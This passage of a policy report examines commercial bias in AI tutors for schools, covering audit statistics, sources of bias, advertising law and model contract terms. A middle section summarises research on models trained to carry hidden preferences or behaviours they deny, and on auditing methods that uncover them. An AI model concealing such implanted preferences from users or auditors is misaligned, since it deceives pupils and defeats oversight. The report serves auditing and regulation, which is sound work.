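The calculations above assume that the conversations are independent. If an auditor asks one question 500 times, the replies tend to be similar because the wording, subject and retrieved passages are much the same each time. The auditor learns a lot about that question but almost nothing about the rest of the curriculum.

Suppose each group of 500 conversations consisted of 50 questions asked ten times each. The 30 mentions could then come from just three questions that triggered the promotion every time. If half the variation in mentions came from differences between questions, a standard correction would divide 500 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. The 500 conversations would then provide only as much information as about 91 independent ones, and the interval for the 4-point difference would widen to about −1.7 to 9.7 points.

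Small changes in wording can change which brands a model recommends. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked OpenAI and Anthropic models to recommend products and services. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of brands on both, divided by the number on either. Overlap averaged 50 to 61 percent when they repeated a question exactly, but fell to 29 percent when they reworded it without changing the meaning, for example from "best" to "top". An auditor who used only one wording could mistake a quirk of that wording for a general bias.

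Adding questions is therefore usually better than repeating them. Żatuchin suggests using a small pilot to set the number of runs per question, which is four times the ratio of the variation between runs of the same question to the variation between questions. If runs vary half as much as questions do, two runs per question are enough. In a set of 250 different questions about brands, one or two were enough.

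Auditors can also gain precision by comparing replies to the same question with and without the sponsor's line, because much of the variation between questions cancels out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends paired comparisons for this reason. The interval must still treat all runs of one question as a group.

### What access each source of bias requires

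An outsider with a pupil's account can measure what the tutor says, but tracing the cause takes more access.

| Source of bias | What the auditor needs | What answers alone can show |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the system prompt | The full prompt, with its past versions | Frequent promotions, but not whether the prompt caused them |
| Sponsored units in the lesson library | The documents, their authors and funders, and a log of the passages behind each reply | One-sided answers on a subject, but not who wrote the source |
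| The model's training | The training data and methods, the model itself and, ideally, an earlier version | A preference, if a question happens to trigger it |
| Payments | Contracts, invoices and records of gifts | Nothing about whether anyone paid |

An outsider cannot detect every commercial influence from a tutor's answers, and payments are the clearest example. A tutor can give the same reply whether it recommends a revision app because the maker paid or because the app is popular. An outsider also cannot establish that a library unit came from a coal company if the text does not mention the company. Ordinary questions, however many, cannot rule out a preference that appears only on a subject nobody tested.

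Comparing the tutor's answers with and without the sponsor's line would not reveal a bias in the library or the model, because that bias would affect both sets of answers equally. The auditor would have to test the library separately, by removing or replacing the sponsor's unit.

### Preferences that come from training

Brand preferences can arise in training without any sponsor. For *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) questioned 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models most often answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. Parikh then examined three openly documented models at successive stages of training. Their choices moved towards such recommended brands by 11 to 24 points at a stage where a model learns which of two answers is better. An auditor who searched the training data for brand names would have found almost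 no sign of this, because in 260,000 pairs of answers used to train one of the models, Parikh's search found the recommended brand in only three of the preferred answers.

Some model preferences match the maker's interests. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 percent of answers, while other companies' models named it in 15 percent. This could affect a pupil who asks a tutor which chatbot to use. The difference does not prove that the preference was deliberate, and the pattern did not extend to other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome browser less often than rival models did.

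Training data can also carry a preference that no reader would notice. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026), researchers trained a small model on number sequences written by another model with a preference for pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the new model named the panda as its favourite animal 55 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a control. The researchers then studied the effect of compressing the model, which companies often do to make models cheaper to run. Compression can alter such a preference, so an auditor should test the version that pupils use.

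Researchers have had mixed success in finding deliberately hidden preferences. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it was trained not to admit. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary chat, and in 58 percent using the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internal workings were less effective than this one.

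Crude advertising was easier to detect than the averages suggest. Self-promotion was one of the behaviours the investigator found reliably through ordinary chat, because it appeared in everyday replies. A preference confined to one subject is harder to find. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta. An automated auditor that had not been told what to look for found it in 33 percent of sessions.

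Their own method raised that figure to 100 percent. It works because the biased model gives words slightly different probabilities than the original model does, even on unrelated questions. The researchers trained a small add-on to make the original model imitate the biased one. The add-on was too small to copy every difference, so it mostly captured the strongest one, and the altered model began to express a preference for Fanta openly. For a hidden preference for owls, the method raised detection only from 37 to 70 percent.

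A school could not use this method on a typical commercial tutor, because it requires copies of both models. Talaei and colleagues also think it worked well partly because the add-on resembled the technique they had used to implant the preference. The method may therefore be less effective against biases that arose in other ways.

### Who could run the audit

The tutor's maker can run the comparison most easily because it can usually see the prompt, the library and the payments, although a maker that rents its model may know little about how the model was trained. The maker also has the most to lose from a bad result, and it could test only the subjects where it expects a good one.

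A school district has more reason to look for problems and can demand access before it signs a contract. But few districts have staff who can calculate these intervals, and a district that has already promoted a tutor to parents may not welcome bad news. A regulator with legal powers can demand payment records that a company would refuse to show a customer, but it cannot test every tutor after every update.

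A paid certifier could spread the cost of expertise over many schools. But if the companies it tests choose and pay it, it has a conflict of interest, because being strict may lose it business to a more lenient rival. A certifier that also sells advice on passing the test has another reason to be lenient. The teachers' union academy has a similar conflict over Microsoft's seal.

Audit methods can have commercial ties too. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product using the Dice Roll protocol. The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of repetitions based on results that turned out to come from synthetic data. Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations and published a detailed correction. There is no sign that the commercial interest caused the mistake, but the episode is a good reason to require certifiers to publish their data and code.

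Districts could reduce the certifier's conflict of interest by paying for audits jointly, or by having companies pay into a fund run by a third party that chooses the certifier. The certifier should publish failures as well as passes. It should also test without warning through ordinary pupil accounts, because an operator could remove a sponsor's line from any account it knew belonged to an auditor.

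Splitting the work is probably the most practical arrangement. The maker would run the full comparison and hand over the prompt, the library's sources and the raw replies. A tester paid by schools would repeat a sample, and a regulator would have the power to check the payments. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes questions for developers about how they processed data, chose a model and measured its performance. An auditor looking for commercial bias should also ask who paid for or supplied anything in the prompt, library or training data.

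### Existing ratings and benchmarks

Current ratings of AI tools for schools concentrate on risks other than commercial bias. Common Sense Media (2025) assessed AI assistants for teachers from Google, Khan Academy, Curipod and MagicSchool in areas including effectiveness, safety and bias, and rated the category a "Moderate Risk." It warned that such tools could become "invisible influencers" on what pupils learn. But the bias it described concerned pupils' backgrounds, and its announcement of the results did not mention sponsors or brand preferences. The union academy's seal covers advertising through limits on the use of pupils' data, but meeting those limits would not show whether a tutor's answers favour a company.

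Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with scoring rules, can also miss commercial bias. According to Zhao and colleagues, three of the main benchmarks for AI tutors, MRBench, MathTutorBench and TutorBench, measure the quality of teaching, such as whether a tutor recognises mistakes, breaks a problem into steps and gives useful feedback. A tutor could do all of this well and still recommend a sponsor's app at the end of every lesson. EduFair-Bench adds fairness between groups of pupils, but none of its nine measures counts promotions or missing facts.

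NIST, the American government's standards agency, has drafted voluntary practices for evaluating language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes their three stages as setting objectives and choosing tests, running the tests, and reporting the results. An audit of an AI tutor could follow the same stages, but its objectives would have to include commercial bias.

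EduFair-Bench would need relatively little change to test for commercial bias. It already repeats the same question with the same simulated pupil, changing only what the tutor is told about her background. A tester could keep the background fixed, add or remove a sponsor's line, and score the replies for promotions and omissions.

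## Disclosure, advertising bans and contract terms for AI tutors

An audit can show that an AI tutor favours a sponsor, but it does not require the company to stop. Lawmakers can require companies to label paid content or keep advertising separate from teaching, or they can ban advertising altogether. Schools can refuse to buy a tutor unless the company accepts their terms. Most existing rules were written for television, websites or social media, and few fit a program that writes a new lesson for each pupil.

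### What a label would have to say

In the United States, the FTC treats disguised advertisements as deceptive. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agency's 2015 policy, which covers advertising that misleads people into believing it is "independent, impartial, or not from the sponsoring advertiser itself." The policy predates today's chatbots, but its wording does not exclude them. A tutor that recommended Chegg because Chegg had paid, without disclosing the payment, would probably violate the policy even if everything it wrote about Chegg was true. For advertisements aimed at children, the FTC considers how an ordinary child would understand them.

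In its guidance for businesses, the FTC recommends labeling paid content with plain terms such as "Ad" or "Paid Advertisement", placed close to the content and easy to notice. It advises against "Promoted", which readers could take to mean that the publisher endorses the content. In a tutor's reply, an adequate label might read: "Advertisement: Photomath pays us to recommend its app. You do not need it for this homework." The label would have to come before the recommendation and make clear where the paid part ends. A tutor that speaks would have to read the label aloud. A pupil who pastes the reply into an essay may still omit the label.

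European Union consumer law already forbids companies to hide that they paid for editorial content or a place in search results. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would be stricter for influencers, who would have to label each paid communication separately as an "advertisement" or a "commercial collaboration", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal defines influencers as traders who use their popularity with an audience, a definition that does not easily fit an AI tutor. But labelling each paid message would suit chatbots well, because a pupil may have forgotten a notice she saw when she opened her account.

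Labels work best when the paid content is separate from the rest of the answer. Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers: naming a product, framing a subject, steering the user towards an action, and shaping the user's preferences over time. A company can put "Advertisement" beside a product's name, but there is nowhere to put a label on a fact that has been left out. To disclose the omission honestly, the company would have to write "This answer leaves out carbon emissions because a coal company paid for it", and if it were willing to write that, it could include the information about emissions instead.

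Qiu and Mei also distinguish paid influence from a company's preference for its own products and from manipulation by outsiders, for example through documents the chatbot retrieves. They suggest disclosure mainly for paid influence, competition law for self-preference and better security for manipulation. A rule requiring labels on paid influence would therefore do little about a tutor that steers pupils towards its maker's other software.

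### Whether children recognise a labelled advertisement

Many children miss advertising labels. In 2015 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, showed children who used search engines a page of Google results in which an orange box with the word "Ad" marked the paid ones. Only 16 percent of those aged 8 to 11, and 31 percent of those aged 12 to 15, recognised the paid results as advertising. The next year, researchers at Stanford University reported that more than 80 percent of the American middle school pupils they tested took an item labelled "sponsored content" for a news story. Both results are about a decade old, and neither involved a chatbot, where an advertisement may look even more like the text around it.

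Recognising an advertisement is also easier for a child than understanding it. An American Psychological Association task force concluded in 2004 that children under about eight generally do not understand that advertisers are trying to persuade them. Older children do, but this may not protect them much. Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper reviewed research on food advertising in 2006 and found no good reason to think that teenagers were less affected than younger children, although teenagers understood advertising better. Different kinds of persuasion seemed to work at different ages.

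Even among adults, more than half in the e-book experiment chose a sponsored book despite labels and a warning. Disclosure to pupils is therefore a weak remedy on its own. Disclosure to schools may do more good, because an official who learns that a coal company paid for a unit can reject it before any pupil sees it.

### The television rules on minutes, breaks and hosts

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces stricter rules for young viewers of American television. In programmes for children aged 12 and under, broadcasters and cable companies may show at most 10.5 minutes of commercials an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. They must separate the programme from the commercials, usually with a short announcement that the programme will return after the break. They also may not let a programme's host or characters sell products during the programme or immediately before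 or after it, a practice the FCC calls host-selling.

The limit on minutes is generous. Channel One, whose teenage audience these rules did not cover, showed two minutes of commercials in every 12, or ten minutes an hour, so it would have met even the weekend limit. A time limit would also do little in a tutor, because a line in the system prompt that favours a sponsor takes up no time. A regulator could instead allow an advertisement in one reply out of five, which matches the weekday share of 12 minutes in 60, but a pupil who asked 20 questions would still see four.

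The host-selling rule is more useful because it deals with the speaker. The FCC adopted it in 1974, reasoning that host-selling takes unfair advantage of children's trust in programme characters. In an experiment by the communication researcher Dale Kunkel (1988), children aged four to five and seven to eight found it harder to tell a commercial from the programme when the same characters appeared in both, and the older group responded more favourably to the product. This suggests that the rule can matter even for children who know what a commercial is.

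The FCC's rule still lets a cartoon character advertise cereal during another programme. An AI tutor speaks throughout the lesson, so it has no separate programme in which to advertise. It also answers the pupil's own questions, corrects her mistakes and may remember her from week to week, so she has more reason to trust it than a character who cannot hear her. The rule does not apply to chatbots, but these examples show what it would probably allow if it did.

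| What the pupil sees | Would the host-selling rule allow it? |
|---|---|
| A labelled box below the answer, in a different style | Probably, as it allows ordinary commercials after a clear break |
| "You could check this with Photomath," in the tutor's own reply | No |
| An introduction that connects the advertisement with her question, like Copilot's "ad voice" | Doubtful, because the assistant leads her into the advertisement |
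| A link to a chat with a sponsor's agent | Only if the agent looks and sounds clearly different from the tutor |
| A suggestion that she upgrade to the tutor's paid plan | No, even though no outside sponsor is involved |
| An accurate account of coal that omits carbon emissions | Yes, because it sells nothing |

A host-selling rule for tutors would therefore stop most spoken promotions, without anyone having to prove that a company paid for them. It would not prevent slanted lessons. It would also need an exception for products that a teacher has chosen, because otherwise the tutor could not tell a pupil which calculator her examination allows.

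European rules address a situation closer to the tutor's. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that the EU's directive on audiovisual media already limits advertising to minors. The directive forbids, for example, advertising that exploits the special trust children place in parents and teachers. It covers television, on-demand video and video-sharing platforms, so it would not apply to an ordinary text tutor, but a legislator could borrow the wording.

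Software can also enforce some separation between answers and advertising. In the design that Xu and colleagues propose, companies first submit fixed advertisements and bid on broad categories such as hotels or food, without seeing the user's question. The model then writes an answer without advertising, and an auction selects advertisements to insert between the answer's sentences, leaving its words and their order unchanged. The operator can check each advertisement for false statements in advance and label it wherever it appears.

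This would prevent an auction from changing the explanation, but an operator could still add a sponsor's line to the prompt that produced it. For pupils, an advertisement between two steps of a proof would also be worse than one after the answer. One author works for Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, and the paper is written for companies that want to carry advertising. In its April 2025 survey of 48 people, only 4.2 percent considered advertising in chatbot replies acceptable, while 64.6 percent considered it unacceptable. The sample is small, but the result suggests that even careful separation may not persuade users to accept the advertising.

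### The European ban on profiled advertising to minors

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests and behaviour. The ban applies to services that publish their users' material, such as social networks and marketplaces.

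ChatGPT probably falls outside it. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the DSA's strictest tier, but as a very large search engine rather than a platform. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives a January 2027 deadline for meeting the extra duties. According to Search Engine Journal, these include assessing and reducing risks, an independent audit at least yearly, and data access for approved researchers. The company must also keep a public archive of its advertisements where that duty applies, which would help outsiders see who advertises beside questions about schoolwork.

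The designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that search is only part of ChatGPT's use. It is less clear that the new duties apply when a pupil asks for help with algebra and the model answers without searching the web.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would close part of this gap. Article 12 would extend the ban on showing minors profiled advertising to traders outside the DSA's platforms. It would also ban advertising to people of any age based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or religion. Another article would prohibit designs that deceive or manipulate users on any trader's website or app, which could cover a tutor that pressures pupils to stay or to buy an upgrade. A company that broke the Act could be fined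 up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The ban in Article 12 covers only profiling, so a company offering an AI tutor could still choose an advertisement based on the subject of the current question, as ChatGPT does when a user turns personalisation off. The ban also applies only when the company knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor, and the company need not collect more data to find out. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog concludes that the ban is narrower than the headlines suggest. The ban could even favour a company that avoids estimating its users' ages over one that tries to identify teenagers and then has to act on what it learns.

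The proposal leaves age checks to the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. That Act would ban addictive design features, require large platforms to show that their products are safe for minors, and require an independent auditor to examine each new product or service. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that it would cover AI companions and chatbots offered to under-18s by very large online platforms. ChatGPT is designated as a search engine, so whether the Act applies to it will depend largely on how the final text defines the services it covers.

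The KIDS Act could also affect the trust that makes host-selling effective. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. A less friendly tutor might be less able to sell to pupils. But pupils may trust a tutor mainly because its answers on subjects such as chemistry are usually right, which a rule on friendliness would not change.

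### American chatbot laws and bills

A general US ban on advertising to children would almost certainly need a new act of Congress. In 1978 FTC staff proposed to ban television advertising aimed at children too young to understand its purpose. Broadcasters and advertisers fought the proposal, and in 1980 Congress took away the FTC's power to use unfairness as the basis for such a rule. The FTC can still act against advertising that deceives children.

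States have begun to regulate chatbots directly. The most useful model for tutors is a 2025 Utah law, H.B. 452, which covers mental health chatbots. If such a chatbot promotes a product in a conversation, it must clearly identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or other deal behind it. The company may not use what a person types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to promote or how to present it. It may, however, use those messages to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself.

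Applied to tutors, Utah's rule would go further than the EU's ban on profiling. It would stop a company from advertising a revision course to a pupil because she had asked about fractions, even if the company stored nothing and did not know her age. It would still allow a labelled advertisement unrelated to her question. The exception would also let the company use the tutor to sell its own paid plan to a pupil who had just written that she was afraid of failing.

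California's S.B. 243, another 2025 law, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. This requirement addresses the incentive to prolong sessions, but not advertising. The findings in S. 4199, a US Senate bill on AI chatbots, list deceptive advertising, prolonged engagement and invasive privacy practices as dangers to minors. Findings explain why legislators want a law, but do not themselves prohibit anything.

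| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FTC's policy on disguised advertising | In force as the FTC's reading of the ban on deceptive practices |
| FCC's children's television rules | In force, for broadcast and cable television |
| DSA ban on profiled advertising to minors | In force for online platforms generally since February 2024 |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026; not law |
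| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026; Parliament and Council had yet to take positions when it appeared; would apply 12 months after entering into force |
| Utah H.B. 452 | In force since May 2025, for mental health chatbots only |
| California S.B. 243 | In force since January 2026, for companion chatbots |
| US Senate bill S. 4199 | A bill of the 2025–26 Congress; lapses in early January 2027 unless enacted |

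### England's standards for AI in schools

England has the most detailed official standards on commercial pressure in AI tutors. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January, lists what products should do before schools consider them safe. It is written mainly for developers and suppliers, but schools can also use it when choosing what to buy.

The standards' section on manipulation says products should not mix teaching help with advertisements or promotional content, steer users to paid options through biased wording or layout, prolong use for engagement or revenue, or flatter pupils. Elsewhere, the standards call for default time limits, including one that only a teacher or administrator can reset. They also call for reports to teachers on how long each pupil uses the product and how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them. These reports give schools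 more information than the login figures that companies tend to present at renewal.

By default, tutors should also start with hints and give a full solution only after the pupil has made a real attempt. This reduces the incentive to please pupils with quick answers. However, the trial in which American students learned more from immediate explanations suggests that the rule may not suit every task.

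The standards are weaker on sponsors and data. A supplier could argue that a labelled box below the answer is not "blending". The manipulation section does not require a company to name the funders of its lesson library, and an accurate unit that omits a risk may not count as promotional. Companies may use personal data for commercial purposes, including training models, only if they have an appropriate lawful basis. The standard on intellectual property is firmer, so a pupil's essay may be better protected than the record of how long she took to write it. A company needs permission, from a parent if the pupil is under 18, before it uses her original work commercially.

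The text makes the supplier responsible for standards that only a company further up the supply chain can meet. A small tutoring company could not excuse a biased reply by blaming the developer whose model it rents, but it may have little power to make that developer answer questions.

The standards are guidance, so compliance is not guaranteed. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomed the update, which drew on discussions with students, but suspected that many tools in schools did not yet meet it. According to 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*, the government had earlier rejected calls for enforceable standards during a parliamentary debate and promised only to "consider consulting" on certification. When LSE announced its audit in September 2025, England had no public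 list of approved products.

On 10 November 2026 the department opened a consultation on a certification scheme that it would run. Lucas (2026) reported in *Ed tech certification scheme* that ministers may legally require companies to participate if too few join. The plans cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). A government certifier avoids the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose and pay their own certifier. But the scheme will concentrate on safety, so its effect on commercial bias depends on whether safety includes the manipulation standard and on how the department tests compliance with it. The EDDS Institute has urged Parliament to require independent audits of how systems behave instead of relying on companies' documents. For example, a company's advertising policy would not reveal a line in the tutor's prompt that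 favours a sponsor.

### Model contract terms

Without waiting for any of these laws, a school that buys a tutor can make the company's promises enforceable and ask for information that no current law requires.

| Commercial pressure | The closest public rule | What a contract can add |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements beside answers | Utah's limits, if a legislature extended them to tutors | A complete ban in the school's tutor |
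| Instructions to favour a sponsor | FTC policy; English standard on manipulation | Access to the prompt |
| Sponsor-written lessons | None that reliably covers omissions | The names of authors and funders |
| Use of pupils' data | Privacy laws | A ban on choosing any advertising from what pupils type |
| Gifts that build lock-in | Very little | A known price after the free period, and a way out |
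| Revenue tied to use | English limits on prolonging use | A fee that does not rise with minutes or messages |

A lawyer would need to adapt the five draft terms below to local law. In them, "the service" means the tutor and everything it shows to pupils or teachers.

#### Advertising

> The supplier will show no advertising in the service. The tutor will not recommend any product or paid service, including the supplier's own, unless the school has approved it in writing. The supplier will not use anything a pupil types or does in the service to choose advertising anywhere.

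A ban on "advertising" alone would lead to disputes over whether anyone had paid for a recommendation. This term follows the host-selling rule and applies even if no money changed hands. If a pupil asks which calculator to buy, the tutor can explain what features she needs and refer her to the school's list. The term's last sentence covers contextual advertising, which the European ban on profiling would not cover.

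#### Sponsor payments

> Before signing, and within 30 days of any change, the supplier will list every payment, gift or discount it has received from anyone with an interest in what the tutor teaches or recommends. It will name the author and funder of each unit in the lesson library, and state what it knows of similar payments to the developer of its language model. The school may publish the list.

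An auditor cannot tell from a tutor's replies whether a sponsor has paid its supplier. The disclosure term has no minimum value, because the commission made little difference to most models in the flight experiment once the prompt included an instruction to favour a sponsor. Some honest suppliers will have the nuisance of listing trivial items, such as a conference lunch, but with a threshold, sponsors would know how much they could give without disclosure.

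#### Changes to the system prompt

> The supplier will give the school the full system prompt and a list of the documents the tutor uses. It will send the school the new version, with the changes marked, at least 14 days before it changes either of these or the language model. It may make an urgent safety repair immediately if it tells the school within two working days.

A company can change a tutor's behaviour overnight by adding one sentence to its prompt. Under the English standards, suppliers should test new versions before release, but they are not asked to show the school what has changed. Suppliers may object that their prompts are trade secrets, and some have put months of work into them. The school could agree that only named reviewers will read the prompt, provided those reviewers can report any instruction that serves a sponsor. If the software assembles a different prompt for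 each pupil, the supplier should hand over the template and the rules for filling it in.

#### Audit access

> The school, or a tester it chooses, may test the service through ordinary pupil accounts at any time without notice. The supplier will provide a test copy in which the tester can remove individual prompt lines and library documents. The school may publish the method and results.

Testers can use the test copy to compare the tutor with and without a sponsor's influence, and the ordinary accounts to check whether pupils get the same tutor they do. A district that found a problem could not warn other districts without the right to publish. California's ban on non-disparagement clauses in some school contracts follows a similar principle.

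#### Exit

> The contract states the full price after any free or discounted period. The school may leave at the end of any term, or at once if the supplier breaks the terms on advertising, payments, prompts or audits. The supplier will export all lessons and pupil records free, in a common file format, within 30 days. If the school asks, the supplier will keep the service running during that time. It will then delete its copies.

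Without this term, a school could be as reluctant to leave its vendor as schools that would have lost their televisions by leaving Channel One. The term doesn't address teachers' habits, so a district might also try a second tutor in a few classes to learn what switching would involve before it needs to switch.

### Cost, free speech, enforcement and free access

These requirements cost money. If a district of 10,000 pupils pays $15 a pupil for a tutor, or $150,000 a year, a $30,000 audit adds 20 percent to the price. Sharing the audit among ten such districts reduces that to 2 percent. Large companies can also handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, so strict terms could leave schools with fewer suppliers and make it harder to switch. The best answer is probably a standard contract that many districts use, so that a small company negotiates only once, with detailed audits only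 for widely used tutors.

The free speech objection is serious in the United States, where the constitution protects truthful commercial speech. Under a 1980 test, a government that restricts such speech must show that it has a substantial interest and that the rule directly advances that interest and is no broader than necessary. The thin evidence on whether advertising in lessons harms pupils would make the second requirement harder to prove. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing, so a law restricting companies' use of pupils' records for advertising could face a similar challenge.

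Courts are more willing to accept a requirement to disclose plain facts, such as who paid. They also allow governments to act against misleading advertising, which would cover much undisclosed promotion by a tutor. Contract terms are legally safer still, because a district can insist that the tutor it buys carry no advertising while the company remains free to sell and advertise elsewhere. A law covering general chatbots used at home would need narrower wording, since adults use them too.

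History supports scepticism about enforcement, since voluntary guidelines for sponsored lessons did little for decades. A single school has limited means to pursue a large company, but it can withhold money. A contract could hold back a tenth of the fee until an audit is complete, or require a refund for each term in which the supplier broke the advertising rule. These terms would not catch a bias that nobody tests for, but they would give the supplier a reason to check its own prompt and library before the school does.

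The hardest objection to banning advertising to minors is that it could hurt pupils whose schools provide no AI tutor and who cannot pay for one. Companies that cannot earn advertising money from minors could charge them, offer them less or exclude them. OpenAI offers teenagers a free version without advertisements, but it has other income. A start-up with no paying adults might be unable to do the same, and a government that bans the advertising may have to pay for these pupils' access.

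A ban that protects only minors gives companies a reason to ask everyone for proof of age, and Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation warned that age verification "would raise serious privacy and data protection concerns of its own." Banning chatbot advertising in all conversations about schoolwork would avoid much of this problem, because companies would not need to know the user's age. However, they would lose advertising income from adult learners, some of whom might prefer advertisements to a lower limit on free messages.
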